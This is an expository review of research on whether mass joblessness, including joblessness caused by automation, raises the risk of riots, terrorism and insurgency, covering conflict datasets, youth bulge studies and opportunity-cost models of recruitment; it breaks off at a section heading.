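# Mass Joblessness from Automation and the Risk of Political Violence

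## What counts as political violence, and how a lost job might lead to it

Automation moves work from people to machines and computer programs. Economists call workers displaced when they lose their jobs this way or to foreign competitors. Many displaced workers find other jobs, and there is still dispute over how many jobs artificial intelligence is now eliminating. But if job losses exceeded hiring for years, a large part of a country's adult population could be without paid work. Government leaders and aid officials have long worried that this would lead to riots, terrorism, armed rebellion, and perhaps the fall of the government.

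Many people expect unemployed young men to be easy to recruit into armed groups because, without a wage, they give up little by joining. Cramer (2015), in *Jobs, unemployment and violence*, called this belief "remarkably pervasive" in international development and thought it rested more on intuition than on evidence. The evidence is limited partly because few low-income countries measure youth unemployment reliably. Economists such as Paul Collier, whose early models of civil war relied on this reasoning, often had to use average years of schooling as a substitute. Research on the fighters themselves has sometimes found the opposite of what the belief predicts. Cramer cites Francisco Gutiérrez Sanín's work on the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla army. Recovered computer files and court records showed that many recruits to Colombian armed groups had jobs with above-average pay when they joined.

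Hardship may still contribute to violence. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth cite studies linking bad weather and commodity price shocks to civil conflict, and their own data show more unrest in European countries after deep cuts in public spending. Cramer himself grants that labour markets often matter for violent conflict. Some economic shocks do lead to violence in some places, but most do not, and it is hard to predict which will.

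### Violence, unrest and joblessness

Political violence is illegal physical force against people or property for a political end. It includes riots, terrorism, assassinations, armed coups and insurgency, which is a sustained armed campaign by an organised group against a government. A review for the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, defines the term in nearly the same way. Its definition excludes force that the law permits police and soldiers to use, but includes force they use illegally.

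*Political violence in democracies* (Ruggeri, Daxecker and Prasad, 2025) instead defines political violence as collective violence, by the state or against it, that aims to change or preserve existing power relations. That definition excludes a lone gunman, such as the one who shot the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024, whatever his motive. The exclusion matters here because, in a rich country, mass layoffs would more plausibly produce one embittered person with a gun than a guerrilla army.

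Unrest is a wider class than political violence because it also includes peaceful demonstrations and general strikes, which researchers often count together with violent events. Ponticelli and Voth sum five kinds of event into one index of instability, which they call CHAOS. Between 1919 and 2008 the average European country in their data had 1.55 events a year: 0.63 riots, 0.48 demonstrations, 0.21 general strikes, 0.17 assassinations or attempts, and 0.06 attempted revolutions. Demonstrations and strikes made up about 45 per cent of the total. By contrast, Marshall, Gurr and Harff (2019), in *PITF*, the dataset of the Political Instability Task Force, record internal wars and failures of governance. A finding that joblessness raises "instability" could therefore mean more demonstrations on the first measure and a civil war on the second.

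Joblessness means being without paid work, whether or not a person is still looking. The official unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so a welder who gives up the search after a year is still jobless but no longer counted as unemployed. If automation mainly discourages people from looking for work, unemployment could fall while joblessness rises, and a researcher who relied on the official rate would look for violence in the wrong years.

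### Who counts what

Much of the evidence comes from four databases of events. The *Cross National Time Series Data Archive* (Banks and Wilson, 2024), the work of the political scientist Arthur Banks and his successors, goes back furthest, to 1815. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) publishes new records every week from sources in more than 75 languages. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), in Sweden, specialises in armed conflict. The Global Terrorism Database comes from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, whose *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) sets out the database's rules.

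| Collection | What goes in | Smallest event that qualifies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and Wilson | Demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations, revolutions, guerrilla warfare, purges, government crises | For a demonstration, 100 people | Relies on press reports; Ponticelli and Voth's figures come from the *New York Times* |
| ACLED | Battles, bombings, attacks on civilians, riots, protests, some non-violent developments | For a protest or riot, three people | Violent demonstrations sit outside its "political violence" total |
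| UCDP | Armed conflict with a government on at least one side; separate series for other organised killing | 25 battle deaths in a calendar year | Most riots and small attacks |
| START | Attacks by non-state actors on people or property, including failed ones | One attempted attack | No state violence; nothing after 2020 |

Suppose 5,000 laid-off workers march on a ministry and some of them burn cars, but nobody dies. The Banks archive would count this as a riot if the newspaper reported it. ACLED would record a violent demonstration, which it does not consider political violence, although it does include mob violence away from demonstrations. UCDP would record nothing because there were no deaths. START includes only calculated acts, so its coders would have to judge whether the arson was one. Burning cars to pressure a ministry is illegal force for a political end, so anyone using ACLED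 to study violence by jobless people should add violent demonstrations back in.

*Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) fills part of the gap in the Uppsala data by adding a data series on loosely organised civilians who challenge the state. This series also has a high threshold, including only cases with at least 25 casualties a year.

Changes in how attacks are recorded can also look like changes in how many occur. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff recorded attacks as they happened until 1997, retrospectively for 1998 to 2007, and as they happened after that. A better system was introduced in 2012, which is part of the reason the recorded total jumped that year. The cards for 1993 are lost, and collection stopped when the money ran out. A researcher comparing terrorism with unemployment across these breaks has to adjust for them. Ruggeri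 and colleagues also worry that quantitative researchers tend to focus on violence that is severe and easy to see, and give too little attention to beatings and intimidation in democracies.

### How common it is

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Eight were between states, and the other 57 were between governments and rebels at home. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo paper, places the 65 in 35 countries, just over one in six of the world's states. They were heavily concentrated, with five civil conflicts at once in Myanmar and more than three conflicts each in Afghanistan, Cameroon, Mali, Nigeria and Pakistan. All six countries are poor or lower-middle-income. DW reported that Africa had the most conflicts, followed by Asia, the Middle East, the Americas and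 Europe.

Death counts are a worse guide here because most of the deaths have little to do with layoffs. Uppsala University estimates that organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine and 76,500 civilians who were killed deliberately, above all in Sudan. Smaller events are far more common. ACLED (2025) recorded more than 205,400 violent events and over 173,900 protests and riots worldwide in the year to mid-November 2025.

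Insurgency is now very rare in rich countries, where the main risks are riots, terrorism and assassination. Ponticelli and Voth's index for Europe, which includes marches, averaged 1.8 events per country per year between the world wars, 1.3 after 1945, and 0.7 from 1994 to 2008. Attempted revolutions averaged about one per country every 18 years over the whole period, but they were clustered, with five in Germany in 1923 alone. Ruggeri and colleagues cite a count of more than 4,500 victims of domestic terrorist attacks in Western Europe from 1965 to 2005, or roughly 110 a year in a population of well over 300 million. They also report that democracies have less political violence overall than autocracies. Terrorism long looked like an exception, but in more recent years autocracies and countries in transition have had more attacks and deaths than democracies.

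### From a layoff to an attack

A layoff leads to an attack only through several steps, any of which may not occur. A claims clerk whose employer replaces her department with software loses income, though how much depends on her savings, her severance pay and whether anyone else is hiring. She may also lose standing. The Social Science Research Council review lists perceived loss of status among four factors that foster violence in democracies, but its cases concern ethnic, religious and party groups, and it is an open question whether losing a job has the same effect.

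A worker who loses her job may blame the company, the government or immigrants, and her hardship then becomes a grievance. If she blames herself or nobody, she may resign herself to the loss and stop paying attention to politics. Unemployed young people may also respond in either way, which is one reason why a youth bulge, an unusually large share of people aged about 15 to 24, does not by itself determine whether political violence follows.

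Angry people still need a way to organise, such as a union, a party, an armed group or a group chat. Ponticelli and Voth found that spending cuts were more strongly linked to unrest in countries with more telephones per head, which fits the idea that people must be able to find one another. Organisation can just as well lead people into strikes and elections instead of violence.

Whether people turn to violence then depends a great deal on the state. According to the Social Science Research Council, people take up violence when they feel strong emotion and believe that they are justified and that no peaceful route will work. Democracies offer peaceful routes, and voters can punish leaders who use force. A government that shoots at marchers closes off peaceful protest, and Ruggeri and colleagues note that some armed groups attack in the hope of provoking that overreaction. A weak state, however,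 may fail to deter anyone from violence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that automation displaces 100,000 workers. Half suffer a lasting loss, a fifth of those blame someone for it, one in fifty of those who blame someone join a militant group, and one in ten of the members use force. That leaves 20 people. Halving any one of these fractions halves the result, so a government can intervene early, with severance pay or public jobs, or late, with restrained policing, and the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either.

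Real links between job loss and violence are less direct. A police killing can create a grievance among people who never lost a job, and the person who turns violent may be a laid-off clerk's son or an employed activist who claims to speak for the displaced. Such indirect links might reconcile Colombia's well-paid recruits with the idea that economic distress matters, but this is a conjecture. Country totals cannot test it because they do not show who committed the violence.

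### Telling cause from coincidence

Suppose Northland has 5 per cent joblessness and 2 riots a year, while Southland has 15 per cent and 10 riots. Comparing the two countries suggests 0.8 extra riots a year for each extra percentage point of joblessness, but some of the difference may come from other causes, such as corrupt courts or an old ethnic quarrel in Southland.

Researchers who use country fixed effects compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything about it that stays constant. If joblessness in Southland later climbs from 15 to 20 per cent and riots go from 10 to 11, while in another year joblessness in Northland climbs from 5 to 10 per cent and riots go from 2 to 3, the estimate is 0.2 riots per point, a quarter of the naive figure. Adding fixed effects for years also removes the influence of shocks that hit every country at once. The estimate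 can still be wrong if something else changed in the same country in the same year, or if riots raised joblessness by scaring off employers.

An instrumental variable is an outside factor that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through it. Suppose Southland exports copper and has no influence on the world price. If a price slump raises its joblessness by 4 points and its riots by 0.4, the implied effect is 0.4 divided by 4, or 0.1 riots per point. But a slump also drains the treasury, and unpaid police may let riots spread, in which case the 0.1 includes an effect that joblessness didn't cause. Ponticelli and Voth use past budget decisions in neighbouring countries as their instrument, on the theory that governments learn from their neighbours. However, neighbours may also share recessions and protest movements, which could bias the estimate.

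A randomised trial avoids these problems by assigning people by lottery. Southland offers 1,000 public-works places, 2,000 people apply, and a lottery decides who gets one. A year later, 20 of the winners and 30 of the losers have taken part in a riot. Because the lottery made the two groups alike, a gap too large to be luck would very probably be due to the programme, though this one could well be luck. Nobody can randomise a national collapse in employment. And if only one applicant in 10,000 would ever join an armed group, a trial of this size would most likely find none in either group. Researchers therefore tend to recruit people already close to violence, such as former fighters.

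The trial's effect sounds much larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. The risk of rioting fell by a third, but that was a fall from 3 per cent to 2, so the government paid for 100 places to keep one person out of a riot. The gap between the two descriptions widens when violence is rarer. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 1 million of them jobless, and 120 violent extremists, and suppose the jobless are three times as likely as other adults to be extremists. Even with that large relative risk, 99,997 of every 100,000 jobless people are not extremists. If joblessness then triples to 3 million and nothing else changes, the number of extremists rises from 120 to 160.

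That sum is weak because it assumes nothing else changes. Recruits attract other recruits, and a state that has lost a fifth of its taxpayers may have fewer police to send. The increase could then be much larger than a third, and a risk ratio estimated from individuals in ordinary times would not predict it.

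## Unemployment, young populations and violence across countries

Researchers have mostly studied the effects of widespread joblessness by comparing countries. They follow many countries for several decades, record whether an armed conflict began or riots broke out each year, and test whether the years with conflict or riots also had high unemployment or a young population. Most of these studies report some link, but the link with age is firmer than the link with unemployment. This makes the findings less relevant to automation, which could raise unemployment but would not make a population younger.

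### Young populations

Henrik Urdal of the Peace Research Institute Oslo did the best-known work on youth bulges. *A Clash of Generations?* (Urdal 2006) found that countries with larger shares of young people had more internal armed conflict from 1950 to 2000, and more terrorism and rioting from 1984 to 1995. Urdal saw two possible reasons. Recruits are cheap when many young people have poor prospects, and large age groups develop grievances when schools and job markets have no room for them. Research on cohort size adds that people born into large generations tend to earn less, so a youth bulge may lower the wage each recruit gives up as well as increase the number of possible recruits.

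In a paper for the United Nations, Urdal (2012) estimated that each extra percentage point of people aged 15 to 24 in the adult population raises the risk of a new armed conflict by more than 4 per cent, after allowing for a country's development, democracy and past conflicts. The risk rises steadily, without the tipping point that the political scientist Samuel Huntington had proposed. Where young people make up more than 35 per cent of adults, as they did in 44 developing countries in 2000, the risk is 150 per cent higher than in a country with an age structure typical of rich countries, where the share is about 15 per cent. The two estimates are consistent, since an increase of about 4.7 per cent per point, compounded over twenty points, multiplies the risk by 2.5.

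If a country with a youth share of 15 per cent has a 1 per cent chance of a new conflict each year, one with a youth share of 35 per cent would have a 2.5 per cent chance. Over a decade, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 10 per cent in the first country and 22 per cent in the second. That is a big difference in risk, but it takes a gap in youth share roughly as wide as the one between Italy and Yemen. A one-point rise in youth share would raise the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 1.05 per cent.

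The result depends on how researchers define a youth bulge. Two influential studies of civil war, by Fearon and Laitin and by Collier and Hoeffler, found no effect of young populations. Urdal attributes this to their measure, which divides the number of young people by the whole population instead of by the number of adults. Take two countries with 100 people each, 20 of them aged 15 to 24. One has 45 children under 15 and the other has 25. Young people are 20 per cent of the population in both, but they are 36 per cent of adults in the first and 27 per cent in the second, so they face more competition in the first. Urdal's measure is more sensible for a theory about competition between generations. However, it is highest where birth rates have stayed high for decades, and those countries differ from others in many ways besides age.

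Later work by Urdal and Bo Malmberg gives some support to that worry. They grouped 175 states, observed from 1950 to 2007, by how fast the number of children was growing. Youth bulges strongly predicted new conflicts where that number was growing fast, but not where fertility had dropped sharply, perhaps because families with fewer dependants can save more, which helps the economy grow.

Weber (2019), in *Age structure and political violence*, reassessed the hypothesis with data on 183 countries from 1996 to 2015, comparing each country with itself over time. When a country's share of young people fell, deaths from terrorism and other internal conflict generally fell too, and this pattern helped predict cases not used in the estimation. These results partly confirm Urdal's, but the link was absent in some circumstances and sensitive to modelling choices. Because age structure changes slowly,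 other slow changes, such as the move to cities, could account for part of the pattern.

In *Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict*, Matthias Flückiger and Markus Ludwig used droughts in sub-Saharan Africa as an instrumental variable, to find variation in the size of the youth population that had nothing to do with current politics. A drought leaves fewer surviving children, so the group aged 15 to 19 is smaller about 15 years later. They found that 1 per cent more people of that age raised the chance of a civil conflict in a given year by 2.3 percentage points, and the chance of a new one starting by 1.2 points. They found no link for the age groups just below and just above.

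These effects are suspiciously large. In a very young country, people aged 15 to 19 make up about a fifth of adults, so 1 per cent more of them adds about 0.2 points to the youth share. That would raise a yearly risk of 5 per cent to about 5.05 per cent by Urdal's figures, but to 6.2 per cent by Flückiger and Ludwig's. It is also odd that the number of people in their early twenties makes no difference, since they do much of the fighting in most wars. Drought may also have harmed the health and schooling of the children who survived, so the instrument may have changed more than the size of the group.

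Conflict has not become rarer as birth rates have fallen, as it should have if age structure were a dominant cause. Urdal projected that the demographic sources of risk would decline quickly after 2010, and by as much as 40 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa by mid-century. The number of conflicts reached a record in 2025. This does not refute the projection, which covered only population size, age structure and infant mortality, but other causes have evidently outweighed those three.

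### Adding unemployment

Urdal's regressions measure age rather than joblessness, which Therese Azeng and Thierry Yogo tried to measure directly in *Youth Unemployment and Political Instability in Selected Developing Countries* (2013). Using country fixed effects and data on 24 countries from 1980 to 2010, they found that youth unemployment significantly raised the risk of political instability. They suggested that the danger is greatest when very high youth unemployment coincides with inequality and corruption. Their instruments were past unemployment and the change in unemployment from one period to the next, and neither is really independent of the other causes of unrest. The corruption or empty treasury that raised unemployment last year may persist and cause unrest this year in ways unrelated to jobs.

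Two years later, Azeng and Yogo updated the work in *Youth Unemployment, Education and Political Instability* (2015) and became more doubtful. They used data on 40 countries from 1991 to 2009 and scored each country by adding up the magnitudes of all its episodes of civil and ethnic violence. The score averages 0.7 in their sample and runs from 0 to 9. A rise of one standard deviation (9.3 points) in their youth unemployment measure raised it by about 0.57. They nonetheless called the relationship "not robust" and youth unemployment a symptom rather than the illness, since slow growth, inequality and inflation predict both unemployment and violence. This time they used the population of the largest cities as their instrument, but big cities also make riots easier to organise.

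Another problem is that their unemployment measure is young people's share of all the unemployed, not the youth unemployment rate. If 47 of a country's 100 unemployed people are young and 20 of the older ones find work, the measure rises from 47 per cent to 59, although no young person has lost a job.

Ibrahim (2019), in *Political Violence and Youth Bulges*, used a much larger sample of 159 countries from 1971 to 2008. Ibrahim put each country-year into one of six categories: peace, demonstrations, riots, guerrilla war, a coup attempt or civil war. A year with several kinds of event counted only as the most serious, so Venezuela in 2002, which had a riot and an attempted coup, counted as a coup year. Ibrahim estimated that the odds of riots, guerrilla war and civil war, relative to peace, rose with each extra point of youth share, but the odds of coups did not. The last column below roughly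 converts these estimates for a country whose youth share is five points higher, treating each form of violence separately.

| Form of violence | Share of country-years | Rise in odds per extra point of youth share | Share with five extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riots | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.5% |
| Guerrilla war | 13.0% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
| Civil war | 2.7% | 7.9% | 3.9% |

Youth share has by far its largest relative effect on civil war, but a five-point increase adds only about one new civil war per hundred country-years.

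Ibrahim also compared the fifth of the sample with the highest youth unemployment to the fifth with the lowest. Where youth unemployment was high, each extra percentage point of youth share raised the odds of riots by 26 per cent and of guerrilla war by 46 per cent. Where it was low, youth bulges did not predict violence. This is the best cross-country evidence that jobs matter, since the same age structure seems to be harmless where young people have work. But the guerrilla war estimate is hard to believe, because it implies that a youth share five points higher would multiply the odds more than sixfold. Ibrahim's model allows for differences between regions and half-decades but not between individual countries, so the high-unemployment group may contain more countries that were already in trouble. The youth share also had no significant effect of its own on civil war, the gravest category,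 in the high-unemployment group.

Al-Jabri, Campbell and colleagues (2022) also examined democracy in *The role of youth bulge on political instability*, using data on more than 100 countries from 1984 to 2019. They found that a youth bulge raised instability by itself and that high unemployment strengthened the effect. In the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and in the Middle East and North Africa, a move towards democracy strengthened the effect further where both the youth share and unemployment were high.

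Their measure of instability, however, is a rating from the International Country Risk Guide, whose analysts score countries for investors. An analyst who reads that a country has millions of idle young people may rate it as risky for that reason alone, even if there has been no violence. The regression would then reflect analysts' beliefs about unemployment. Ratings can capture tension that newspapers don't report, but a finding about ratings is weak evidence about violence.

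The studies also disagree about education, which matters because automation may displace clerks as well as labourers. Azeng and Yogo found that schooling weakens the link between youth unemployment and violence. Bilal Barakat and Urdal, using data on 120 countries from 1970 to 2000, found that large groups of young men were more dangerous where few had finished secondary school, and saw no evidence that rapidly expanding education increased the danger. Weber, however, found that although strong labour markets generally suppressed the harmful effects of a youth bulge, growing youth cohorts combined with expanding education often led to more violence even when youth unemployment was low. Ibrahim found a similar interaction for civil war where youth unemployment was high. These results could be reconciled if schooling calms people when suitable jobs follow and embitters them when they don't,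 but this would fit Weber's finding about low unemployment only if the jobs on offer were worse than graduates expected.

### What the unemployment rate misses

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that compiles most international unemployment figures, published new figures for young people in August 2026. According to UN News' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again*, 12.4 per cent of the world's labour force aged 15 to 24, or 67 million people, was unemployed in 2025, up from a two-decade low in 2023. The rate rose in 105 countries and fell in 58. It was highest in the Arab states, at 26.2 per cent, and North Africa, at 22.6 per cent. It rose most steeply in North America, from 8.3 to 9.8 per cent in two years. In northern, southern and western Europe combined, it was 15 per cent.

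The most violent countries do not have the highest unemployment rates. FRED's *Youth Unemployment Rate for Countries with Fragile and Conflict Affected Situations*, a World Bank series, gives a 2025 rate of 11.2 per cent, which is below the world average and well below the rate in much of Europe. Youth unemployment also does not rise with the share of young people in the population. When Ibrahim sorted country-years into ten groups by youth share, average youth unemployment was 17.3 per cent in the group with the lowest share and 16.6 per cent in the group with the highest.

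The definition of unemployment explains much of this. The official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it counts almost any work in the survey week as employment, even a few hours selling phone credit at a bus stop. In a country without unemployment benefit, few people can afford to do no work for long. UN News reports that nearly nine in ten workers aged 15 to 29 in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work informally, without a proper contract or social protection.

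Suppose two countries, one poor and one rich, each have 100 young adults, 40 of whom are studying. In the poor country, 55 of the other 60 do some work, mostly odd jobs, 3 are looking for work and 2 have given up. The unemployment rate leaves out people who are neither working nor looking, so it is 3 out of 58, or 5 per cent. In the rich country, 45 have regular jobs, 12 draw benefits while they look and 3 have given up, so the rate is 12 out of 57, or 21 per cent. The poor country's rate is about a quarter of the rich country's, although its labour market is worse. If a factory in the poor country then installs machines and dismisses ten young workers, and all of them are selling fruit on the street by the next survey, the unemployment rate does not change.

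A broader ILO figure includes everyone aged 15 to 24 who is not in work, education or training. In 2025 this was 257 million people, a fifth of the world's young people. At most 67 million of them were officially unemployed, so at least 190 million were neither studying nor working nor looking for work. The figure still excludes young people who get by on informal work such as selling fruit, because they count as employed.

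*Unemployment and Participation in Violence* (Cramer, 2010) is a background paper for the World Bank. Cramer wrote that there is "barely any reliable evidence" on youth unemployment for any developing country. He noted that Collier's first models of civil war included unemployment as a variable, but that it became less prominent with each version. He also doubted that the division between employed and unemployed is the right one to study, since irregular work, underemployment and the kind of job on offer may matter as much.

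Azeng and Yogo's sample shows the gaps in the data. Of its 421 country-years, 259 come from Latin America and the Caribbean and only 40 from sub-Saharan Africa, including 12 from South Africa. Liberia, Sierra Leone and Niger contribute one year each. Estimates now fill many of these gaps, and the World Bank series for fragile countries relies on modelled figures. But where no recent survey exists, statisticians infer the unemployment rate from other information about the country, so a regression of violence on that rate partly measures how violence relates to the other information.

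Random errors in the unemployment rate make a real effect look smaller, so some of the weak results above may hide a stronger link. The errors caused by informal work are not random. Poverty lowers the measured unemployment rate and also raises the risk of conflict, which can hide a true effect or even reverse its sign. Cramer's critique therefore weakens confident claims that unemployment doesn't matter as well as confident claims that it does. It applies much less to the findings about age, which rest on population counts. Youth bulges predict violence better than youth unemployment does, perhaps partly because governments measure population more accurately than employment.

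### War, weak government and reversed causes

War destroys jobs, so countries at war would have high unemployment even if unemployment never caused a war. Elhaj Mustafa Ali, Mahjoub Elsheikh and colleagues (2025), in *Youth Unemployment and Resilience in Eastern Sudan*, surveyed 385 people aged 15 to 24 after war broke out in April 2023 and found 75.3 per cent unemployed. A national survey in 2022 had put the figure at 24.7 per cent. The two surveys may not be fully comparable, but a threefold difference almost certainly reflects a real rise. In northern Ethiopia, *The relationship of armed conflict with education and employment of youth* traces how the war of 2020 to 2022 disrupted the schooling and work of young people in combat areas, using a small sample of 140.

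Researchers can reduce this problem by studying only the year in which a conflict begins, as Urdal does, or by using the previous year's unemployment. Neither step removes it entirely, because employers may stop hiring and investors may leave months or years before the fighting if they expect it. Unemployment would then predict a war that it did not cause.

Weak government is harder to control for. A state that cannot collect taxes or run honest courts tends to have few good jobs, because firms do not invest there, and many rebels, because nobody stops them. Country fixed effects help only if government is equally weak throughout the period, but the governments of most interest are those that are collapsing.

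The effect of unemployment on terrorism seems to depend on the quality of government. *Is Youth Unemployment Related to Domestic Terrorism?*, a cross-country panel study from 2020, links youth unemployment to domestic terrorism only in combination with corruption, ineffective government or the absence of the rule of law. It found no significant link with transnational terrorism. Bad government may turn frustration over unemployment into violence, for example by closing off peaceful remedies. Or bad government may itself cause the attacks, and high unemployment may merely be a sign of where government is worst. The regression would look the same either way, so it cannot show whether creating jobs or improving the courts would do more to prevent attacks.

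*Does corruption trigger political instability?* (2025) uses data from more than 100 countries from 1984 to 2022 to test whether young populations and youth unemployment make corruption more destabilising. A youth bulge had this effect more strongly in oil-exporting countries than elsewhere, which is surprising because governments with oil money are supposed to be able to buy off discontent.

The largest recent estimate comes from a study of eight West African countries from 2000 to 2024, including Mali, Niger, Nigeria and Ghana, which a researcher summarises in Peace News' *Jobs Before Guns*. The study used world prices of oil, cocoa, gold, uranium and cotton as an instrument for youth unemployment and found that a one-point rise in unemployment went with about four more militant events per country per year. This is better evidence about commodity slumps than about unemployment, because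 the price of gold also affects what a militant group can earn by seizing a mine, and the price of oil affects whether Nigeria can pay its soldiers, so attacks could increase without anyone losing a job. The measured unemployment rate in these countries also misses most informal work, so a one-point rise may reflect a much larger deterioration.

### Results by form of violence

The evidence on riots is weak. Urdal's 2006 study found more rioting in younger countries, and Ibrahim's estimate for riots only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance. In a study of 27 Indian states from 1956 to 2002, Urdal found that youth bulges were associated with more Hindu–Muslim riots only where urban inequality was high. Urdal and Kristian Hoelscher studied 55 large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2006 and found that large groups of young men generally did not raise the risk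 of violent or peaceful disorder. Since riots happen in cities, this result deserves more weight than a positive one from national averages, though Urdal concedes that good measures of exclusion within cities were lacking.

Nkansah (2022), in *Youth Cohort Size, Structural Socioeconomic Conditions, and Youth Protest Behavior*, found that young people in democracies were more likely to demonstrate peacefully when their generation was large, but less so when youth unemployment and university enrolment were also rising. Nkansah infers that unemployed graduates lack the resources to protest. Kumove and Dyrstad (2025), in *Do Youth Bulges Affect Voting and Protesting?*, found that Africans protest less as they age but saw no clear difference between generations. On this evidence, a youth bulge produces more protesters because it contains more young people, not because growing up in a large generation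 makes each person more likely to protest.

Urdal found a link between young populations and terrorism, which was stronger when the economy was shrinking or higher education was expanding. Weber's figures on deaths also support the link. The only finding on unemployment that holds up is its link to domestic terrorism in badly governed countries. It provides little evidence about rich countries with working courts, except that the average effect there is probably small.

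The evidence is strongest for low-level armed conflict, which includes most insurgencies. Urdal, Weber, Ibrahim, and Flückiger and Ludwig all found more of it where there were more young people, as did the Indian study, which used different methods and data. The link is weaker for larger wars, although Ibrahim's results point the other way. Slides on Urdal's work published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington describe the result as robust for low-intensity conflict but not for full-scale civil war. The link may also depend on what the fighting is about. *Youth bulge and civil war* (Yair and Miodownik, 2016) found that youth bulges predict the start of non-ethnic wars but not ethnic ones, whereas an earlier project funded by the American government had found an effect on ethnic conflict.

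Joblessness might explain why young populations have more insurgencies, but few of these studies show that it does. *Youth Cohorts and the Risk of Conflict Recurrence*, a global analysis of countries emerging from war, found that fighting was more likely to resume where there were more young people, but its data did not support the idea that economic exclusion explained the link. Urdal's 2012 paper reports that long-term economic decline did not increase the effect of youth bulges on armed conflict. Ibrahim's split sample points the other way, but it has the weaknesses already described. Local studies of insurgency can better answer this question because they can use data on wages and recruits from the same district.

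There is almost no evidence on whether unemployment or a young population makes coups more likely. Ibrahim found no overall effect of youth bulges on coups, which makes sense because a coup needs only a few officers. Azeng and Yogo found that youth unemployment predicted failed coups in some versions of their model and successful coups in none, but their sample contained only seven failed coups and three successful ones. Models that forecast regime breakdown come from separate research and use other predictors. None of these studies counts assassinations separately, so they cannot show whether more joblessness would lead to more lone attackers.

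## Whether lost wages make recruits cheaper

A recruit's opportunity cost is what he gives up by fighting, mainly the wage he could earn lawfully. People who believe unemployed men are easy to recruit reason that losing a job lowers this cost. Gary Becker set out this reasoning for crime in 1968, and Herschel Grossman applied it in 1991 to rebels who divide their time between work and fighting. The best tests follow districts or towns within a single country as jobs and wages change.

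### Threshold wages

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple version of the model. Suppose that N people in a region might join an insurgency. Each has a threshold wage, and prefers joining if lawful work pays less than that. Thresholds differ because some people care more about the cause, fear risk less or mind violence less. Let F(w) be the share of people whose threshold is w or lower. If lawful work pays w, the N(1 − F(w)) people with thresholds above w join.

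In an invented region of 100,000 people, 1 per cent need more than $10 a day to stay in lawful work and 2 per cent need more than $8. At a wage of $10, 1,000 people join. If the wage falls to $8, the number of recruits doubles to 2,000, even though 98 per cent of people go on working. The increase depends entirely on how many people have thresholds between $8 and $10. If only 1.1 per cent needed more than $8, the same pay cut would add 100 recruits. Nobody can observe thresholds directly, so the model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

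Automation may eliminate some people's jobs while leaving most wages unchanged. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 lose their jobs and can find only odd jobs at $2 a day, and that 6 per cent of people need more than $2 to stay out of the armed group. Then 600 of the displaced join, along with 900 of the 90,000 who still earn $10. Joblessness has raised the number of recruits by half, from 1,000 to 1,500, yet most of them could have kept a full wage. The model is therefore compatible with armed groups full of men who had jobs, like those in Colombia, though it has more trouble explaining recruits who had earned above-average pay.

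Berman and colleagues identify three assumptions that users of the model often leave unstated. The first is that fighting is a full-time occupation, so nobody can hold a job and be an active insurgent. The second is that fighting needs little skill, so a job for an ordinary unemployed man removes a possible recruit. The third is that the armed group is short of recruits. All three can be wrong. A farmer can pick coffee by day and lay mines at night. A group that has plenty of volunteers but lacks explosives, cash or safe houses will not carry out more attacks just because another thousand men are out of work.

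### Unemployment and attacks in three wars

Berman and colleagues tested the model in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines. For Iraq they used the American-led coalition's records of 148,546 attacks on coalition and Iraqi government forces between 2004 and 2007, and matched them to household surveys from three of those years. For the Philippines they coded more than 22,000 incidents from army field reports. For Afghanistan they followed about 360 districts through 2008 and 2009. They compared each district or province with itself over time. If lost wages make recruits cheaper, attacks should have risen where unemployment rose.

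Higher unemployment went with fewer attacks in all three countries. In Iraq, an unemployment rate 10 percentage points higher went with about 0.07 fewer attacks per 1,000 people each quarter, against an average of 0.26. The paper's discussion gives a much larger effect, but that figure does not match its own estimates. Fighting also destroys jobs, which should have pushed the correlation the other way.

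The evidence from any one country is modest. If unemployment and attacks were unrelated, an estimate as negative as the Iraqi or the Afghan one would turn up about one time in ten. The Philippine result looks much firmer, but it shrinks to well within its margin of error in an alternative model designed for event counts. Berman and colleagues rely on combining the three countries, which makes a positive relationship very unlikely, and that conclusion is safer than the claim that unemployment reduces attacks.

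They offer three explanations for the pattern. One is that poverty makes information cheaper. Armies buy tips, as the British did in colonial Malaya, where they paid informers more for information on a platoon commander than on a common soldier. When households are poorer, the same budget buys more tips and the army catches more insurgents. Another is that security measures such as checkpoints, curfews and blast walls keep out customers and deliveries as well as bombers, so unemployment rises as attacks fall. The third is predation, in which insurgents fight hardest over prosperous places because there is more to take.

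To choose among these explanations, Berman and colleagues measured how precise insurgents' attacks on troops were, meaning how often they killed no civilians. In Iraq, 92 per cent of attacks met this standard. An insurgent surrounded by informers or checkpoints may be unable to wait by the road and set off a bomb by hand, so he leaves one that a passing vehicle triggers, and more bystanders die. This effect should be strongest in crowded places. In densely populated Iraqi districts, higher unemployment went with less precise attacks, and the same was true in the Philippines after 2000, though not before. The result is consistent with both informers and checkpoints and cannot distinguish between them. It also counts against the idea that the jobless turn against the government, since neighbours hostile to the government would keep quiet about insurgents and make precise attacks easier.

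Much of the unemployment in these districts came from the war itself, which greatly limits what the study can show about automation, since automation would cut the demand for labour from outside the conflict. Berman and colleagues accept that extra unemployment may still cause some extra violence, hidden by the stronger forces they describe, and they warn against concluding that creating jobs causes attacks. Attacks are also an imperfect measure of recruitment, because a district that insurgents control outright may see no fighting, though the researchers doubt that this explains their results. A better test of the model needs a fall in wages that the fighting did not cause.

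### Coffee and oil

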